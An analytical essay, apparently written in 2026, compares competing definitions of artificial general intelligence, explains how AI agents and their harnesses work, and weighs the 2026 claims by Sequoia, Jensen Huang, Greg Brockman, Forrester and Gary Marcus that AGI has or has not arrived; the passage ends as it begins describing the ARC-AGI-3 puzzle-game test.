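# Do AI agents and record investment mean that AGI is near? How investors and analysts use the term

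## What does AGI mean, and what is an AI agent?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks, unlike narrow AI, such as a chess program, which does only one kind of thing. There is no agreed definition beyond that, and researchers and companies differ over which tasks count, how well a system has to do them and how to test it. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using software tools and acting on the results. In 2026, investors, chief executives and analyst firms began to say that AGI had arrived, citing record investment in AI and agents that work for hours. Others looked at the same products and spending and said that it had not. Some of that disagreement is about facts, but a good part of it is about what the two terms mean.

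### From a book title to a business goal

Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper that few people noticed. The current use of the term comes from a book title. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a collection on ambitious AI projects with Cassio Pennachin, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that this title was too controversial, so he asked friends for a better one, and Shane Legg, who later cofounded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In the finished book, *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) described the field as "explicitly focused on engineering general intelligence in the short term", so the idea that AGI is near is at least nineteen years old.

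The field was small and slightly disreputable. Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that the first AGI workshop, in 2006, drew researchers who had kept quiet about their AGI ambitions for fear of damaging their reputations. Annual conferences followed from 2008. He also said that a main goal of building the community was to make it easier to fund his own projects. His associate Bruce Klein had struggled to recruit investors and decided that raising AGI's profile had to come first.

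Companies then took up the term. According to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, DeepMind was the first to make AGI a business goal, putting the phrase on the front page of its 2010 business plan. OpenAI, which now makes ChatGPT, made AGI its mission five years later. Critics see a commercial motive. The AI Now Institute, in *The AGI Mythology*, describes the promise of a transformative technology as central to how the companies pitch investors.

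The meaning of AGI has drifted. Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (September 2026) that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, or when they are wondering whether a machine is conscious. OpenAI's own usage has also varied. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which differs from the definition in its Charter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles in April 2026, and heise online, in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), saw in them a shift of emphasis from AGI toward questions of power. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) still opened its public policy agenda with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

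### Four definitions

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Because the definition requires autonomy, a system that needs a person to direct every step does not qualify, however capable it is. The standard for performance is work that people pay for. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that compares nine earlier definitions, counts it as an advantage that this standard can be measured, but raises two objections. First, some aspects of intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear price. Second, a definition based on economic value seems to require deployment, but a system might be able to do a job and still not be used for it, for legal or social reasons.

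Morris and colleagues replace the single threshold with two scales. Performance is depth: how a system compares with people at a given task. Generality is breadth: the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance. The performance levels above plain software are:

- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
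- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow on these scales, while the ChatGPT of 2023 was general but only Emerging. A "Competent AGI" has to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks and be able to learn new skills. It doesn't have to do physical work, and it can qualify by demonstrating these abilities without being deployed. Morris and colleagues consider this level the best fit for many older definitions of AGI. They place OpenAI's definition two levels higher, at Exceptional, so two people can both use a published definition and mean very different systems. The paper doesn't specify which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass.

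*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". It measures this with tests of ten broad abilities, including knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, vision and speed. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from a century of test results, and the tests are adapted for machines. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total score, and 100 percent is AGI. One of the ten is storing new long-term memories, so a system that retains nothing from one task to the next can score at most 90 percent. The paper calls its target "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and does not offer the score as a predictor of automation.

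Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, set the lowest bar for AGI in their 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They argue that generality is the key property and that language models already had it in five respects: the topics they cover, the tasks they perform, the kinds of data they handle (text, images, sound), the languages they use, and their ability to take on a new task from an instruction or a few examples. They acknowledge that the models made mistakes, but compare them to ENIAC, the 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but was still the first general-purpose electronic computer.

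Morris and colleagues accept the point about generality but think it needs a performance requirement, since a model that can attempt mathematics but often gets it wrong is not yet general in a useful sense. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was blunter, and in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023) he placed the essay in a line of premature announcements going back to the 1960s. The position still has supporters, and Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes four San Diego academics who argued in *Nature* that AGI has arrived.

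| Question | OpenAI, Charter | Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | Hendrycks and colleagues | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks? | Most economically valuable work | Most cognitive tasks; no fixed list | Tests of ten cognitive abilities | Nearly any information task that people can put into words |
| Compared with whom? | "Humans", unspecified | Adults who have the skill in question | A well-educated adult | No fixed group |
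| How reliably? | Better than people; no error rate given | At least the median; share of tasks left open | Full marks on all ten, including a test for made-up facts | Competently, with many flaws allowed |
| Physical work? | Not stated | Not necessary | Excluded | Not necessary |
| Lasting learning? | Not stated | Must be able to learn new skills | Yes, a tenth of the score | Learning within a prompt is enough |
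| Ability or economic effect? | Performance at paid work | Ability | Ability | Ability |

Whether a system counts as AGI depends heavily on which people it is compared with. A model that drafts a passable lease does better than nearly all adults with a high-school diploma, but may still fall short of the median property lawyer. Google DeepMind has used both comparisons. Morris and colleagues compare systems with people who have the relevant skill, whereas Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites a far higher bar from Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, which is performing better than the smartest humans at all cognitive skills. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, defends the comparison with skilled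 people because employers hire specialists for most jobs, not people picked at random. That group seems right for claims about replacing workers, but less obviously so for claims about how closely a machine resembles a human mind.

People also dispute whether the definition of AGI should include physical work. Excluding it makes AGI easier to reach and test, but leaves out valuable work such as plumbing, nursing and construction. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that a definition restricted to cognitive tasks is not really general, and adds that human cognition is not general either. Goertzel, writing about his own term, similarly conceded that every real system will be better at some problems than at others.

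"Learning" can also mean either picking up a new task or retaining it. A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt and retain nothing of it in the next conversation. It would then need the same examples again, whereas a new employee is expected to remember their training.

### How an agent works

Definitions of AGI also differ on whether it must act by itself, which is why agents are relevant. OpenAI's Charter requires it to. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which rates definitions of AGI for clarity, finds that the approach of Hendrycks and colleagues is precise about the comparison group but does not specify whether answering prompts well is enough.

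"Agent" has no settled meaning either. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that the word may describe a system that calls a tool, one that pursues a many-step objective independently, or one that adapts over time. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, emphasizes a language model's control over its own process and its use of tools. But the products share a fairly simple underlying structure.

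1. The **model** is a large language model. Given some text, it produces more text. Alone it cannot open a file or send an email.
2. **Tools** are functions in ordinary software that fetch information or change something: a web search, a calendar, a program that runs code. The model uses one by producing a tool call, a piece of text that names the function and fills in the details.
3. The **harness** is the software around the model. It supplies the user's request and the list of tools, runs the tools that the model calls, and keeps a record of what has happened so far.
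4. The **loop** is the repetition. The harness adds each result to the record and passes the record back to the model, which produces the next step. This goes on until the model produces a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost.

Suppose someone wants to move a dentist's appointment to a free afternoon next week. A basic chatbot writes a polite email, and the person checks the calendar, sends the email and deals with the reply. In an agent, the model first calls the calendar tool, and the harness returns next week's entries, which show that Tuesday and Thursday afternoons are free. The model then calls the dentist's booking page for Tuesday, but the page returns an error because another patient has taken the slot. With the error now in its input, the model tries Thursday, the booking goes through, and the model sends the user the new time. Both products could use the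 same model, but with the chatbot a person carries out the steps between the request and the result.

A long-horizon agent keeps this loop going on one task for hours or longer and corrects its own mistakes. Correction is essential because an agent that has a 99 percent chance of getting each step right, but never fixes its errors, would complete a 100-step task correctly only about 37 percent of the time.

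It is therefore hard to tell how much of an agent's success comes from the model and how much from the harness. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, since that is what people use, but they acknowledge that this makes the same model seem more intelligent inside a better harness, as if handing someone a calculator made them cleverer. A speaker at the World Science Festival attributed most of the recent progress to the harness (loops, conditionals and code interpreters) rather than to bigger models. If that is right, a better agent is weaker evidence of a more general model than it appears to be. Enthusiasts argue that models already have the raw intelligence for AGI and lack only the right scaffolding, another word for the harness. Todd answers that models also lack some of the skills themselves, and that AGI doesn't exist yet if the scaffolding it needs hasn't been built.

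Being an agent also does not make a system general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) says that agents vary in generality, and the agent in the dentist example might handle only appointments. Morris and colleagues reserve "agent" for the top of a separate scale of autonomy, a fully autonomous AI that works without continuous oversight and can tell when to consult a person. They expected such systems only with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence, so if agents in that strict sense were here, AGI would very probably be here too. Companies use the word far more loosely, and the existence of what they call agents does not show that AGI is here.

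### AGI is here, AGI is near, AI will be very profitable

People often run these three claims together, although any of them could be true without the others.

Settling whether AGI is already here requires a definition of AGI and a test of existing systems. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could say in 2023 that AGI had arrived, and Todd could say that the much stronger models of early 2026 were not AGI, without disagreeing about what any model could do.

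The claim that AGI is near is a forecast, so it needs a definition of AGI, a measure of the distance left, and a reason to expect continued progress on the abilities that are still missing. Fast progress in coding, for example, does little for a system whose main weakness is lasting memory. The answer can also depend on the definition. Someone can consistently believe that AGI arrived with the first good chatbots and that machines able to outperform people at most paid work are decades away.

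Profit depends on what customers pay and what the service costs to run, so narrow products can earn a great deal. Todd notes that AI might transform the economy by excelling at scientific research while remaining unable to do most other jobs. An AGI, however, might earn its makers little if the law kept it out of many jobs, or if several firms had equally good systems and competed the price down to cost. Claims about profit and claims about AGI are hardest to tell apart when profit is the test of AGI, as in the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI that, according to press reports Kahn cites, set the mark at $100 billion in profits.

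AI agents and record investment can be evidence about AGI, but only with further assumptions. Agents that work for hours are evidence that AGI is here if AGI is defined by sustained work, but much weaker evidence if it is defined by memory or breadth of ability. Record investment suggests that AGI is near only if investors are betting on AGI, rather than just on software that many businesses will pay for.

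## What do investors, executives and analysts mean when they say AGI has arrived?

The investors, executives and analysts who said in 2026 that AGI had arrived used different definitions, and the best-known statement included no definition. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because a system could meet one definition but not another.

### An investor's definition

In *2026: This is AGI*, published in January 2026, the venture capital firm Sequoia defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out". This definition is functional, meaning that a system qualifies by what it gets done, not by how it works or how it scores on a test of mind. The firm says that investors lack the moral authority to propose a technical definition, and it accepts that such loose wording won't settle any philosophical debates. It is interested in the practical needs of someone with a job to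 do, who wants an AI that can take the goal and find a way to reach it.

Sequoia divides this ability into knowledge, reasoning and iteration, and ties each to a recent advance. Knowledge comes from pre-training, in which a language model learns from a vast amount of text. This made ChatGPT possible in 2022. Reasoning comes from giving a model more computing time to work through a problem before it answers, as OpenAI did with its o1 model in late 2024. Iteration comes from long-horizon agents. In Sequoia's view, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and its rivals had crossed a threshold only weeks before the essay appeared. The firm credits two methods for this. AI labs train models to stay on track for longer through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for good results. Companies that build products on top of the models design harnesses to compensate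 for the models' known weaknesses, for example by condensing a long record of work to fit in the model's input.

Sequoia's definition excludes software that follows a fixed script. It also excludes the original ChatGPT, which could not iterate, so Sequoia sets a higher bar than Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who thought the language models of 2023 were already general enough. But the definition doesn't specify a minimum range of tasks, a comparison group or an error rate. A modern chess program has knowledge from its training, reasons by looking ahead, and keeps refining its choice until its time runs out. It therefore meets the definition taken literally, although it is narrow AI. Sequoia presumably means the ability to figure out a wide range of things, but it doesn't say how wide, and how wide the range must be is a large part of the disagreement about AGI.

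### What one good example can prove

Sequoia supports the definition mainly with a story about recruiting. A founder asks an agent to find a developer relations lead, someone who promotes a company's software to programmers. The candidate should be technical enough to impress senior engineers and should enjoy posting on Twitter. The agent first searches LinkedIn by job title and gets hundreds of profiles, which don't show who is any good. So it looks for conference talks on YouTube, finds more than 50 speakers and keeps those whose talks drew a strong response. About a dozen of them have a real following on Twitter. The agent then looks for those who have posted less in the past three months, on the theory that they may be losing interest in their jobs. Of the three who remain, one has just started a new job and another has just raised money for their own company, which leaves a woman whose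 employer recently laid off marketing staff. The agent drafts an email to her, and the whole search takes 31 minutes.

If it happened as described, this is impressive, and it fits the definition well because the agent meets dead ends and changes its approach without instructions. But it shows at most that an agent can do this once. Sequoia doesn't name the founder or the product, give the number of attempts, or report whether the woman replied or took the job. An agent that found a good candidate in only one search out of five could produce the same story. Some of the steps are also guesses, since people post less when they are ill or busy too. And with a shortlist of one, the founder can't see whether the agent discarded somebody better. A real test would give agents and human recruiters the same large set of vacancies and compare their hires after a year in the job.

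Anecdotes can also point the other way. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It did the job, but he had to supervise it for three hours. This anecdote is no more representative than the recruiting story, and GPT-5.6 is not OpenAI's latest model. But it shows why the amount of supervision matters, because an observer who saw only the finished playlists would count the task as a success.

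Sequoia acknowledges that agents still hallucinate (state false things as fact), lose context and "sometimes charge confidently down exactly the wrong path". Early in the essay, it says that generally intelligent agents can work by themselves for hours, fixing their own mistakes. Near the end, it tells founders that their agents can probably work reliably for about 30 minutes. Both could be true if agents can run for hours but become unreliable after the first half hour, though that would be a serious weakness in an employee. Sequoia responds that the failures are increasingly fixable and that the length of task agents can handle is growing exponentially. That is a reason to expect AGI later, but Sequoia claims that AGI is "here, now".

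The essay also proposes a test, which Sequoia credits to Sarah Guo, of whether you can hire an agent. It lists products that it thinks pass or soon will. Harvey's agents work as junior lawyers, XBOW attacks a client's computer systems to find weak points, Juicebox is a recruiter and Harmonic's Aristotle is a mathematician. Most of these are specialists. Together they may show that AI can do many jobs, but AGI usually means one system with a wide range of abilities. A defender could reply that the language models underneath these products are general, and the list does include general models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude. In that case, the specialist products show how much tailoring a general model still needs before customers will pay for it. Being hired also involves more than completing tasks. A law firm expects a junior lawyer to remember last month's cases, take on unfamiliar duties and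 answer for mistakes, and Sequoia doesn't check its examples against any of these expectations.

Three months later, Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026), a summary of the conference the firm held on April 20, made much the same argument without mentioning AGI. In the keynotes, Sonya Huang declared 2026 the year of agents, and the three ingredients were now models, tools and harnesses. These are parts of a product, whereas January's list described the abilities of a mind. Her colleague Pat Grady compared AI to the arrival of cars rather than to faster horses, and urged founders to exploit the gap between what models can do and what the largest companies have put to use. Konstantine Buhler expected AI to do to cognitive work what the Industrial Revolution did to manual labor. A founder could follow this advice without taking a view on whether AGI exists. The claim that matters for Sequoia's purposes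 is that agents can now do work that customers will pay for.

### A billion-dollar company, then no definition

In March 2026, on Lex Fridman's podcast, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, made his first widely reported claim that AGI had been achieved. Fridman defined AGI as an AI that could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and asked whether this might happen within five to 20 years. According to Kahn, Huang answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." He added that Fridman had said a billion but not forever, so a company that was briefly worth that much would count.

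Building a billion-dollar company is an odd test of general intelligence. It is narrower than most definitions, since a person can build a valuable company while lacking many ordinary human abilities, and a person of normal intelligence will almost certainly never build one. The test also gets easier to pass in a boom, even if AI doesn't improve, because a company's value depends on what investors will pay for it.

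Huang gave no example of a company that had met Fridman's test. Six months later, Gil Luria, a technology analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the idea would remain hypothetical until one person with an AI model, or an agent alone, had built such a business. In the same podcast, Huang put the odds of 100,000 agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". That is consistent with his claim but shows how limited it was, since Fridman's test requires only a much smaller company, which need not last.

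His next comments were more guarded. On August 26, in Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), the analyst Ben Reitzes asked what AGI and self-improving AI would do for demand. Huang replied that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI", and then called such milestones "kind of senseless at this point". His evidence was that agents improve with use. After each run, an agent reviews how it could have done better and updates its skill file, a document of instructions that it reads on the next run. This is a real form of learning, although it changes the agent's notes and not the model, and Huang himself called it loose and coarse-grained. The idea of AGI "for many tasks" is harder to make sense of, because the G stands for "general". Huang went on to say that what matters to the industry is that AI does useful work, that its output sells at a profit, and that more computing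 power would bring more profit. These business claims could all be true of AI that was not general.

Eleven days later, on September 6, Huang dropped the qualification and posted "AGI has arrived", referring to OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. He didn't define AGI or mention the billion-dollar company. In support, he said that OpenAI had trained the model on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. An earlier post, which he deleted, had put the number at 300,000. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, adds that 400,000 more were on the way. The number of chips doesn't show how capable a model is, because a failed training run could use just as many.

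Nvidia has a large financial stake in the answer. On the August call, its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that the company had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs, and that OpenAI's existing and planned commitments came to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing equipment. Huang was therefore announcing the success of a customer in which he hoped others would invest. One crypto executive nonetheless called him the "most credible referee" of the matter. Huang knows the hardware, but that doesn't make him independent. Nvidia's share price fell 2 percent on the first trading day after his announcement.

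### Did OpenAI formally declare AGI?

Brockman, OpenAI's president and cofounder, expressed a personal opinion about AGI's arrival, first in an interview recorded before Astra's release and then at a press briefing on September 3, the day of the release. The company did not declare that AGI had arrived, although some headlines gave that impression.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called AGI "almost this blurry thing" that people define for themselves. He said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everybody would recognize, but it hadn't turned out that way. The interviewer suggested that a system would have to learn continuously to count as AGI. Brockman considered it a minor detail whether a system stores its memories in the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) or in a written scratchpad. He cared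 about whether the system can learn from its user and adapt to what that person needs.

Near the end, the interviewer asked Brockman whether AI would ultimately become uncontrollable. Brockman said that "in some ways" the AGI era had begun, a remark that later made headlines. An era can begin without an exact start date. He added that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. If it is the next one, then by most people's standard AGI had not arrived when he spoke.

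Brockman was a little bolder with reporters. According to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) quotes him as adding, "I think we're there." *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he said AGI had come in bits and pieces, and that it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI.

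Someone at the briefing then asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". That reply does not confirm a formal declaration, and it is hard to see how anyone could test whether a product had met a spiritual concept. The New Stack, a technology news site, reported the exchange, and Siegler quotes its report at length in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. The company's written announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, opens by calling the model the world's "most intelligent and aligned", which compares it with other models, not with people. Siegler concluded that Brockman was treating AGI as the marketing term it had become, and predicted that every headline would carry the line about the AGI era. Axios put the line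 in its headline and attributed it to OpenAI.

The argument behind the slogan was that Astra can operate a computer much as a person does, by reading the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. Earlier agents mostly relied on connectors, pieces of code that link a model to one particular program, and Brockman told Stratechery that agents could not use software without one. An agent that can use any program through its screen can attempt a far wider range of tasks, so this is a relevant argument about generality, and a better one than the number of chips. Axios describes a video in which Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court.

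But being able to open a program is different from being good at the job people use it for. The standard in OpenAI's Charter is paid work, and the evidence for meeting it would be success rates across many occupations. OpenAI published a range of benchmark results, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* points out that one of the company's own benchmarks of economic work was missing from the launch. Astra may have done well or badly on it, or OpenAI may not have run it. In any case, readers lacked some of the most relevant numbers for checking Brockman's belief against the Charter.

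Brockman also said that OpenAI's staff had carefully written skill files to show its models how to do things inside the company. With Astra, a number of these files made performance worse, because the model could find better approaches by itself. He compared them to training wheels. If other users find the same, less of an agent's success now comes from its scaffolding, and a good agent is stronger evidence of a capable model than it was before. This is an insider's report without published figures, but it deserves more attention than the "AGI era" slogan because outsiders could measure it.

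### Criteria published in advance

Forrester, which sells research and advice to businesses, was more careful. In August 2025, a year before Astra, it published a report with a definition of AGI and a forecast, which Forrester's *Are We Ready To Talk AGI Yet?* summarizes. Forrester defines AGI as software that can pursue goals by itself in different domains, which requires it to learn new skills, collaborate with people and machines, and build software tools. The firm chose abilities that a customer could observe to avoid both vague comparisons with human intelligence and measures of economic effect. It also complained that software vendors were "agent-washing" their products, making them sound like AGI when they were not.

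Forrester expects AGI to develop in four stages:

- **Competent AGI** works in one domain under supervision, carries out tasks that last for days, and critiques and refines its own work.
- **Independent AGI** works across related domains with little oversight, negotiates priorities and builds systems for a whole department.
- **Strategic AGI** manages long projects in many domains, develops new knowledge and may even found businesses.
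- **Superintelligent AGI** surpasses people in most intellectual work. Forrester considers its effects pure speculation and advises clients not to focus on it.

Founding a business belongs to Forrester's third stage. On that scale, Huang's claim in March was far more ambitious than Forrester's own claim in September, although both used the term "AGI".

The 2025 report put the first stage between 2026 and 2030. Huang's post came three days after Astra's release, followed by Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, which scored the model against the three abilities. Forrester judged that Astra could clearly build tools, because it wrote its own software libraries unprompted while playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a player has to work out. In the firm's view, Astra passed on self-learning "just barely", because it identified gaps in its knowledge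 and corrected itself but lost everything it had learned when the session ended.

Forrester finds Astra weak at collaboration. Today's models can ask questions to clarify a goal, though unreliably, and the first stage requires only that. They can't negotiate trade-offs, adapt to someone's preferences over months or build up the shared background that colleagues have. Astra barely passed the threshold on two of the three abilities, but Forrester still concluded that the first stage had arrived.

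Publishing criteria in advance is a strength, because someone who writes a definition after seeing a product can choose only the features the product has, and then no result could have counted against the claim. For the same reason, medical researchers register the outcome they will measure before a trial begins. Sequoia's essay is open to the suspicion that it fitted its definition to the product, because its final ingredient, iteration, was what coding agents had become good at a few weeks earlier. If the models of 2026 had been unable to write new tools or correct themselves, they would have failed Forrester's published criteria, and anyone could have pointed this out.

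A standard fixed early can still be low, and fixing it early doesn't settle who does the scoring. Forrester judged its own forecast using words such as "effective", which have no defined threshold, whereas the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues at least produces a number. Part of the verdict looks shaky even on Forrester's terms. Its general definition of AGI requires software that acts autonomously across domains, but its first stage, "competent AGI", requires only effective work in one domain under close supervision, so a system could reach that stage without meeting the definition. The description of that stage also fits much of what most people call narrow AI. Morris and colleagues also use the label "Competent AGI", but their standard is much harder to meet.

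Second, the first stage includes carrying out interrelated tasks over days, and the September verdict contains no score for that. Most of the evidence comes from one test made up of games, which can show that a model works out new rules but not that it collaborates well or keeps a project on course for several days. The score also depends on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that preserved more of the model's reasoning between steps. Forrester acknowledges this and counts it as a reason for saying "barely".

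The firm also exaggerated at the end, writing that the first stage had come a year earlier than anybody had thought remotely possible, even though its own range began in 2026. Forrester also has something to sell, since the post closes by inviting clients to book a session on what to do next. But that interest is weaker and less one-sided than Nvidia's, because an advisory firm can sell guidance about AGI that is still five years away and may lose clients who act on a false alarm.

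### Who is moving the goalposts?

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who had rejected the 2023 claims, responded to Huang within hours. Forrester quotes Marcus as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and that the post was an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI.

The lack of a definition is a more serious complaint than Huang's financial interest, because without a definition nobody can say what would show the post to be wrong. Forrester agreed with Marcus on this point, and said that Huang's statement sounded more like marketing than measurement. A financial interest doesn't make a claim false, but it is a reason to ask for evidence that would convince somebody without the interest. If Huang had supplied that evidence, his interest would hardly matter.

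Marcus has a broader objection, which would apply to Forrester too. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, he argues that people who announce AGI confuse performance on individual tasks, often well-known ones, with intelligence as a whole, and that their claims depend on redefining what AGI has historically meant. The first point is right to an extent, because a long list of passed tests may leave out whatever the system can't do. But if performance on tasks never counted as evidence of AGI, it would be hard to say what could. Marcus does accept it as evidence, since he has bet money on a list of tasks, but he wants harder and more varied tasks than the ones AI companies advertise.

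Forrester in turn accused Marcus of redefining AGI. It said he had helped develop the definition based on a well-educated adult but then shifted the debate to the ten requirements in a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. Forrester thinks the biggest mistake independent observers make is raising the standard for AGI whenever AI reaches it.

The dates don't quite support this. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, drew up the bet soon after Brundage left OpenAI in 2024, and the definition based on a well-educated adult appeared in 2025. Marcus may now prefer to cite the harder of the two, but it was published in advance, like Forrester's stages, and he didn't write it in response to Astra. Under the bet, if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus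 picks.

Forrester's argument about how hard the tasks are is stronger. The bet combines criteria for AGI with criteria for matching leading humans, which is a different standard. One task, Roytburg reports, is writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay. Very few well-educated adults could do that, so a system that failed at it might still match a well-educated adult in every respect. But "superintelligence" is the wrong name for this level, because some people do write such screenplays. The bet tests for a level between AGI and superintelligence, near the ability of the best human in each field.

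Some standards for AGI have also become easier to meet. Huang's criterion in March was a billion-dollar company, and by September he gave none. OpenAI used to define AGI as outperforming humans at most paid work, but has since described it as a spiritual concept. It would be fairer to hold everyone to the last standard they published before Astra came out than to ask which side has shifted. By that test, Forrester's claim holds up in part, though the multi-day tasks haven't been scored. Brockman's belief remains unproven under the Charter's definition. If AI still lacks abilities tested by the definition Marcus helped to write, such as storing new long-term memories, he can reasonably say that AGI hasn't arrived by that definition, but he can't use the screenplay as evidence.

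### The term in company filings

Statements like these reach the public through podcasts, posts and essays, where loose wording carries little risk. Companies are more careful in the documents they file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, because they can be liable for misleading investors. The Motley Fool's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026) counted 29 companies that had used AGI-related language in these documents since January 2023, 21 of which had started after June 2025. By comparison, 437 of the 515 companies in the S&P 500 and Nasdaq-100 stock indexes, or about 85 percent, cited AI in general in their annual reports in 2026.

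The number of companies mentioning AGI is growing fast from a very small base. A company might mention AGI as a goal, as something a supplier is working on or as a danger to its business, so the 29 companies that used the word were not necessarily saying that AGI is here. If executives across the economy believed that it had arrived and would soon change what their companies were worth, many more of them would probably have told their shareholders.

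The Motley Fool's headline, which refers to "smarter-than-human AI", is another example of the term AGI being stretched toward superintelligence. Executives have encouraged this. In January 2025, according to Kahn, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was starting to aim at superintelligence. Around the same time, he told an interviewer that AGI had become "a very sloppy term". A company that talks this way can treat AGI as nearly achieved and still raise money for a larger goal.

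The table sets the main claims side by side, with Marcus for comparison.

| Speaker | Definition of AGI | Evidence offered | Stake in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia, January 2026 | The ability to figure things out | One recruiting story; a list of products; a growth curve | Invests in technology start-ups |
| Jensen Huang, March 2026 | An AI that can build a $1 billion company, even briefly (Fridman's wording) | None; no such company named | Nvidia sells the chips and has put nearly $50 billion into frontier labs |
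| Jensen Huang, September 2026 | None | Astra's release and the number of Nvidia chips used to train it | The same |
| Greg Brockman, September 2026 | "Blurry"; a system that learns and adapts to its user | Computer use, demonstrations and benchmark scores | President and cofounder of the company that sells Astra |
| Forrester, September 2026 | Software that pursues goals across domains by learning, collaborating and building tools; the first stage needs only one domain | Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3, scored by Forrester | Sells research and advice about AGI |
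| Gary Marcus, who says it hasn't arrived | Matching a well-educated adult; harder tasks in the bet | The lack of a definition or evidence in Huang's post | His reputation as a skeptic, and $2,000 for charity |

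## Do today's systems pass the tests proposed for AGI?

GPT-6 Astra has passed one prominent test of progress toward AGI, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3. Newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4, have since done about as well. Nobody has shown that any of them passes the other main tests, and Astra has no published score on some of those tests. Judging a single model by each definition is helpful because any difference between the verdicts must then come from the definitions.

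### Puzzle games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the ARC-AGI-3 test, defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. The player has at most five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by experimenting and then plan how to win. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help. They contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so knowledge of the world doesn't help much. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

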